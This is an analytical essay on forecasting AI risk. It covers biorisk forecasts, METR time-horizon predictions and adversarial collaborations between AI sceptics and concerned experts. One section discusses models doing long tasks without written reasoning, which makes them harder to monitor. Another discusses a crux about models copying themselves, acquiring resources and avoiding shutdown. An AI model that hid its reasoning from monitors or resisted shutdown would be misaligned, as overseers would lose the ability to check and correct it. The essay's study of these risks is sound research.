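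The outcome must also be in real doubt, and the disputed claim must be more likely under one outcome than the other. In these invented examples, a reader starts 30% sure of a disputed claim.

| Kind of question | Chance of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result in doubt and relevant to the claim | 50% | 50% | 10% | 20 points |
| Result almost certain | 95% | 31% | 11% | 1.9 points |
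| Result in doubt but barely relevant | 50% | 31% | 29% | 1 point |

In each row, the two later beliefs average 30% when weighted by the probability of each result, as Bayes' rule requires. "Will the next leading model outscore virologists?" is now a question of the second kind, because only a failure would be surprising.

### The 2025 study of AI and biological risk

The best-known conditional forecasts about AI and biology come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again for each of 13 scenarios about what AI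 could do by early 2026.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That is about a fivefold increase in the odds. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

These figures also suggest that the experts thought the scenario was unlikely. If one person held both median views, the overall 0.3% would be a weighted average of the risk with such an AI and the risk without it. A 10% chance of the AI arriving in time would put the risk without it at about 0.17%, and any chance above 20% would make that risk negative, which is impossible. Most participants did in fact expect AI to reach this level only after 2030.

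The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested virologists in teams and found that o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, a few months after the survey. The survey participants' forecasts had been wrong by at least five years. According to the institute, AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The rise to 1.5% is not an estimate of the harm done by the ability to answer virology questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander uses an election to explain the problem. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already bad, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy without causing one. Similarly, if AI matched top virologists by 2026, it would probably also be advancing quickly at many other things, some of them more dangerous than answering questions.

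Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could get closer to identifying causes by making separate forecasts for many combinations of conditions, which would be far too tedious for people. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well AI identifies causes in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### Whether anyone moved

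If the experts had meant what they said, their estimates should have risen to around 1.5% once they learned about o3. The closest check is a later survey of 77 people, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Active Site approached the institute about it in August 2025, four months after o3 reached the virology mark. The panel's median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%.

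Three quarters of the panel gave a risk of 1% or less. The typical expert's answer from the first survey would have been unusually high in the second, so the panel was not simply split between people who had changed their estimates and people who hadn't. The later survey also used a broader definition that counted outbreaks costing at least $1 trillion even if fewer people died, which should have raised the estimates.

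Different people answered the two surveys, so we can't tell whether any individual failed to change their view. Some members of the second panel may not have known about o3's result. Others may have known but decided that a test AI passed so early could not mean much. People may also imagine a more dramatic world when they read a hypothetical scenario than they see when it comes true.

I think the first panel's fivefold increase was probably too large. Parry and colleagues asked the second panel to imagine that a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of novices with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. The panel's median risk estimate rose to 0.7%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. A physical trial is much closer to a real attack than written questions, so it should change forecasts more. Yet the first panel had expected to change its forecast about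 twice as much in response to the written test.

After the real trial found no significant benefit, 65 panel members answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change in the expected direction. The range of estimates also narrowed considerably, though participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result.

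The panel's earlier predictions of the trial itself show why it helps to forecast more than one quantity. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed with the internet and 40% with AI, while the median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the superforecasters were much closer on how hard the work was. But the virologists were closer on the relative effect of AI, because they predicted it would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters predicted it would double the rate.

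Companies took some of the measures the first panel had recommended. Experts thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the annual risk would be 1.25%, but that strong safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would bring it back to 0.4%. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their biological safeguards within months of o3's result, though each acted under its own safety policy and not because of the forecast. The other measures required government action, including a rule that the most capable models stay closed. Developers have since released open-weight models that outscore experts on similar questions.

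### Forecasts of AI's time horizon

Forecasts about ability are easier to check than forecasts about epidemics. In late 2025, when METR's longest published horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, a METR employee informally asked colleagues where the 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. Cotra forecast the same quantity in January 2026 and revised her forecast in March. The table compares these forecasts, and one of how well models would do without writing out their reasoning, with the most recent estimates.

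| Forecast | Prediction | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | 68% chance of more than 16 hours, 29% chance of more than 32 | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Median 24 hours, with a 20% chance of about 40 or more | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours | About 40 hours |
| Without written reasoning, 2026 | Could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, 30 minutes by the end of the decade | 15 to 40 minutes |

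The 40-hour figure is Faisal's "work week" for models such as GPT-6 Astra. If it holds, both events in the staff poll happened. The Brier score, one measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1. The poll scores 0.10 for the 16-hour question and 0.50 for the 32-hour one, an average of 0.30. Lower is better, and answering 50% to both questions would have scored 0.25. Two closely related questions and about a dozen respondents are too few to show much about the staff's skill, but the poll does show that people whose job is to measure AI expected slower progress.

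Cotra had started from the long-run trend, which pointed to a little under 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent acceleration was real. Less than two months later she wrote that her forecast already looked "much too conservative". Of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and she found it hard to believe that models would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

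Her March revision may have gone too far, which would mean she first underestimated AI progress and then overestimated it. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 40 hours in late November would become about 52 by the end of December. Her January median would then be too low by a factor of 2.2, and her March figure too high by a factor of at least 1.9. The year isn't over, though, and she said in March that METR might be unable to measure the true figure.

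Others see a consistent bias. Alexander says top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved math problems, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in September. But AI did less well in the novice trial than forecasters expected, and Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on AI companies' revenue. Forecasters seem to misjudge how test scores, practical help and commercial use relate, and shortening every timeline wouldn't fix that.

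A missed forecast can also be evidence for slower progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

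### Seven minutes without written reasoning

Developers look for bad behaviour in the steps that reasoning models write out before answering. A model that can do long tasks without writing anything down is harder to monitor. Researchers therefore estimate a separate time horizon for models that must answer immediately. Using data up to April 2026, one team gave a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

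In September the team tested GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon probably at 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. By that estimate, AI passed the level forecast for 2028 more than a year early and may already have passed the level forecast for the end of the decade.

The size of the jump is very uncertain, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks. A curve fitted to the main set of short-answer tasks gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. When they left out the sets Astra had nearly mastered, they got 9 minutes. With one imaginary set instead of ten, the estimate is usually over an hour.

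The researchers defended the assumption of total failure by noting that Astra already did poorly on some short puzzles, so it was reasonable to expect it to fail at some much longer tasks. A reader agreed that such tasks probably exist, but objected that Astra might well succeed at about half of new tasks lasting two to four hours, which would make the assumption badly wrong. Both points seem right, and they suggest that one number describes this model poorly. Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours across the 16 sets of tasks that still gave a usable horizon, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes. The claim "more than 7 minutes" is therefore likely to be true averaged over all the tasks, but it is false for many kinds of task.

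### Forecasts that leave the dispute open

Sceptics of forecasting can point to cases like this one, in which the event arrives and people still disagree about whether it happened. METR's staff anticipated this problem and gave only about a 60% chance that their question would have a clear answer. METR's November update then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the forecasts will be scored on a different test from the one they were made for. ErnestScribbler also showed that a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3. Applied to 40 hours, that gives a range from 17 to 92 hours. The whole range is above 16 hours, so the 16-hour question still has a clear answer, but the 32-hour question doesn't because 32 falls within the range.

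Forecasters can avoid most of this by predicting the published figure instead of the true one. "METR will report a horizon above 32 hours" can be judged true or false even if METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are wrong. But the published figure may be less relevant to what people care about, so it helps to also predict how well it will hold up.

A saturated test is a harder problem because the forecast can come true without anyone being able to measure it. One remedy is to forecast results on a few named tasks far beyond current models, which can be judged pass or fail without a curve. Another is to say in advance which harder test will replace the first if scores get too close to the maximum.

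People may also redefine a threshold once AI has met it. This is sometimes justified, as when a test turns out to reward knowledge of the literature instead of practical skill, and a rule against ever changing a threshold would force people to keep using bad tests. Forecasters can score the original forecast on its original terms, then write a new one and explain the change. It also matters who decides whether a threshold has been met. For example, Anthropic's threshold for research speed depends on a baseline that the company and outsiders could choose differently, so a forecast about it should name the judge.

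The most serious problem is that experts who are surprised by an AI's abilities often don't change their beliefs about harm. This can be reasonable. Someone who thinks attackers mainly lack materials or organisation, for example, should hardly react to a virology score. They can show this in advance by giving nearly the same probability of harm for a high score as for a low one. If they instead say that a high score would raise their estimate fivefold, and then don't change it when they see one, they should explain why.

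Nobody can settle the matter by waiting for an epidemic. If the annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of 50 years without one is 86%, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is 47%. Even 50 years without an epidemic would therefore be less than twice as likely under the lower estimate. Forecasters need an intermediate outcome that people can observe.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. The report equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Readers can dispute each number separately, and researchers could use a harmless virus to test the 10% figure.

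### A question about novices and a question about hacking

The dispute over novices is partly about whether hands-on skill or outdated models held people back in 2025. A good conditional question would be:

*If someone repeats Active Site's trial by the end of 2027, with at least 75 novices in each group and models released in 2026 or later, will the group with AI finish all three core tasks at a rate at least 10 percentage points above the internet-only group? For each answer, how likely is it that at least one in ten novices with AI could make a harmless virus from start to finish within six months, in a later trial?*

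A gap of 10 points would appear in fewer than 1% of trials this size if AI made no difference, and in more than 90% if the true success rates were 25% and 5%. The second half of the question is closer to the danger than the core tasks are, and researchers can check it safely. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters expected success at the core tasks to go along with success at a full protocol of this kind.

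Here is how two people might answer, with invented numbers.

| | Blames outdated models | Blames lack of hands-on skill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 10-point gap | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of later success if there is a gap | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of later success if there is no gap | 15% | 5% |
| Chance of later success overall | 37.5% | 8.5% |

They start 29 points apart, and either result would bring them closer together. They would end up 20 points apart if the trial found a gap and 10 if it didn't. The panel that forecast the first trial would expect no gap, since its median prediction for a 2026 repeat was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed.

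In hacking, the open question after AISI's December test is whether models can beat a network that someone is actively defending. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes AI-generated forecasts of cyber risk every week. For its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), it also asks the models how catastrophic risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. "Faster than expected" is too broad to settle an argument about defenders, and when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A narrower question would be:

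*If AISI tests a publicly released model at least ten times on Zero Energy by the end of June 2027, with a security team responding to alerts and no unintended access, will the model take over the network in at least half of the runs? For each answer, how likely is it that the NCSC will report, by the end of 2028, that an AI agent took over a monitored company network without human direction?*

A model with a true success rate of 20% would have about a 3% chance of passing this test, while one with a 70% rate would have about a 95% chance. If AISI never runs the test with defenders, nobody gets a score. Forecasters should answer the second part twice, once assuming an open-weight model can do the same and once assuming none can. The NCSC has found that attackers often use cheap open models, so a forecaster may think a closed model's success matters much less than how soon attackers can get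 a similar model.

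## Joint studies by people who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on which results would support each side. People who only write down their forecasts in advance can still argue about whether the test was fair once they see the result.

### An experiment about Linda

The best-known early example is a psychology paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), which describes a dispute that Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman tested together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The three called the method new, but had to publish an *Erratum* (2001) after Edwin Locke told them he had already done something similar with two opponents.

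The dispute was about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate in a story that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had given volunteers. Most volunteers thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical feminist bank teller. Hertwig suspected some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as covering both groups, like "friends and colleagues". He predicted the error would disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman predicted it would remain.

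They asked separate groups of students how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. The table shows the average answers.

| Description | Experiment 1: one unrelated group to estimate as well | Experiment 2: no other groups | Experiment 3: five other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

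Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. Nobody had expected the other groups to matter so much. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people do not always judge by resemblance. They still disagreed about why the results differed. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

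Mellers and colleagues turned their experience into a set of rules:

- The two sides look for results that would change their minds at least a little. They also say how they would interpret results they don't expect, and the arbiter writes this down.
- They accept that the first study will be inconclusive and let each side propose one more.
- The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
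- Everyone signs one article and works to agreed deadlines. If they still disagree, each side adds a discussion of limited length.

Adversarial collaboration seldom produces a clear winner. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that researchers who choose a test on which every theory makes a prediction may end up testing only a side issue.

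### Sceptics and worried experts on AI catastrophe

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a much bigger question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

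The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The institute expected this group to put the risk above 10%.

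For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and met in pairs by video, usually with a moderator.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk of catastrophe at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

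In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader argued that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record. But that record comes mostly from questions about the next year or two, and it is weaker on AI. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

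### The crux about copying itself and avoiding shutdown

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk each person's answers implied if the event did not happen.

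They scored each crux in two ways. "Value of information" measures how much learning the answer would change one person's forecast on average. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20% might give an event a 35% chance of happening, and would raise their forecast to 28% if it happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. A crux with those numbers would have been fairly strong for the concerned group. "Value of discrimination" measures how much learning the answer would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts on average.

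The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could, "in the wild", copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The researchers illustrated this crux with two participants they called Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
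| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. With that probability as the weight, the gap afterward would average 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and reported that resolving the crux would close 5.35% of the gap, or about 1.2 points.

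Finding these abilities would push Blake and Yael further apart. The gap between them narrows on average only because the abilities would probably not be found, which would make Yael worry less. The median sceptic would react to the finding more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate of the risk tenfold to 1%, but gave the abilities only a 1% chance of being found.

The wording might also cause trouble. One sceptic pointed out that a model could meet all three conditions "only barely". A reader of the study wondered whether a model would have to break into secure computing clusters to count as copying itself, which would be much harder than meeting the other conditions.

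### Why evidence from the next few years moved people so little

Part of the reason is mathematical. If Blake and Yael had given the finding the same probability, the gap between them could not have shrunk on average, because each person's possible later forecasts must average out to their current one. Two people can expect an event to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is. People who expect similar things by 2030 but very different things afterwards therefore shouldn't expect the evidence from 2030 to settle their argument.

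The two groups disagreed mostly about the longer term. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI might first cause one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

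Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected physical work, a few difficult tasks and slow adoption to hold AI back for much longer.

Many capability results would have changed the forecasts little. For example, the median person in each group would not have changed their forecast if AI wrote published review articles and top-ten phone apps on its own. The sceptics were looking for evidence of harmful behaviour or new lethal technology, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI safe.

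Each group's most informative crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would worry much less if leading safety researchers changed their minds, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said this would not change their view at all. A joint study is therefore more likely to persuade both sides if the team includes people each side trusts.

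### Common ground between two views of the future

*AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI's effects will spread gradually, like those of electricity or the internet. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. They found none, and were surprised that their predictions largely overlapped.

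That November, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement listing 11 points of agreement. It says that AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Both sides thought that "strong AGI", AI able to do virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed that nobody had solved how to align AI with human values, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more open about their work.

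Kapoor and Narayanan still disagreed with *AI 2027* about what would happen once AI could do AI research. *AI 2027* predicted very rapid progress, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected the need for real-world data and experience to limit it. They also disagreed about how much benchmarks reveal. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, whatever the scores, while *AI 2027* treated some of METR's tests as important evidence that AI was getting close to automating AI research.

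The statement gives one clear observation that would separate the two views. If someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, Kapoor and Narayanan would accept that the normal-technology view had failed or was no longer useful. They also said they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself. Neither observation would give much advance warning, and the *AI 2027* side named no near-term result that would count against its view. The two sides said they were working on measures that would distinguish their views earlier, but they do not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

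Kapoor and Narayanan helped launch CRUX, a project that gives AI long, messy tasks in the real world. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes the project's first test, in which an AI agent built and published an iPhone app with only two errors, one of which a person had to fix. Such tests could provide the missing measures, but none of the paper's 17 authors came from the *AI 2027* team.

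Opponents can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029, but AI solved a Millennium Problem in September 2026. Some people might not count mathematics as science, but the forecast already looks too cautious.

The *AI 2027* team has also shortened its timelines considerably since then. If Kapoor and Narayanan still hold their 2025 views, the two sides now disagree about the near future, so a joint test would be more useful than it was then. It still might not settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) concluded from the July workshop that new data might not be enough, because each side interprets it using different assumptions about how AI research works.

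### Calls for a joint study of biological risk

In an online debate about whether open-weight models increase the risk of bioterrorism, one critic urged biosecurity organisations to invite trusted opponents into adversarial collaborations and pay them for their time, especially if the organisations wanted new laws but could not publish all their evidence. The critic said they should also explain how they thought an attack would happen, and what would show that AI did not add to the risk. A SecureBio employee replied that governments often base security laws on secret information, but welcomed the general idea.

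As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an adversarial collaboration on a biological or hacking result. Some projects come close. SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the transcripts from the laboratory trial with novices, and METR examined evidence inside Anthropic. But neither project had opposing sides design the study together and agree in advance on what each result would mean.

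### A joint trial with novices

A repeat of Active Site's trial would be a good place to start. One team would consist of people who blame outdated models for the 2025 result, and the other of people who blame a lack of hands-on skill. A statistician whom both teams trust would act as arbiter.

The arbiter would randomly assign beginners to three groups: internet only, internet plus current AI models, and internet plus a correct cloning design written by an expert. The third group is the important addition because it would show how many beginners can do the bench work once they have a workable design.

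Before the trial, the teams would fix the model versions, the training in using them, the rules on AI search summaries and the standard for success. The main comparison would be cloning success with and without AI. They would also agree on what to conclude from each result, for example:

| Result for cloning | What the teams would conclude |
|---|---|
| The AI and expert-design groups both do much better than the internet group | Current models remove a real obstacle, and hands-on skill matters less than the second team thought |
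| Only the expert-design group does much better | Good designs help, but current models don't reliably provide them |
| Neither group does much better | Bad designs were not the main obstacle, and the first team was probably wrong |

The arbiter would publish the success rates for every group and task, with confidence intervals and the teams' original predictions beside them. Each team could then add a short comment and propose one follow-up, such as giving people more practice with AI. The arbiter should also report how many people finish all three core tasks, so that readers can compare that number with the 2025 result.

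Cost is a serious obstacle. With 150 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cloning success from 18% to 32%. At the 2025 trial's cost per person, a trial with 450 participants would cost about $5.6 million. Halving the size of each group would halve most of the cost, but it would also reduce the chance of detecting that rise to about 50%.

Models may also improve faster than the teams can finish a trial. The teams could agree on the rules once and reuse them for later rounds. Between rounds, they could ask a few beginners to design a cloning experiment with each new model and have experts check the designs. If the designs improved a lot, the teams would have a reason to run the full trial again.

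Secrecy is easier to manage because the tasks use harmless materials. The teams would still need developers to supply models without some of their usual safeguards. The contract should let developers ask an independent biosecurity reviewer to remove dangerous details, but not let them block an embarrassing result. The arbiter should say what the reviewer removed and whether removing it affected the conclusions.

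The participants will never be fully representative of attackers, but the teams could recruit some people with a science degree or a little laboratory experience, divide them evenly among the groups and report their results separately. The teams may also be unrepresentative. The Forecasting Research Institute chose people partly because they seemed likely to work well with opponents, so less cooperative critics might reject a result that both teams accept. Inviting those critics to comment on the design before the trial would at least draw out their objections before anyone knows the result.
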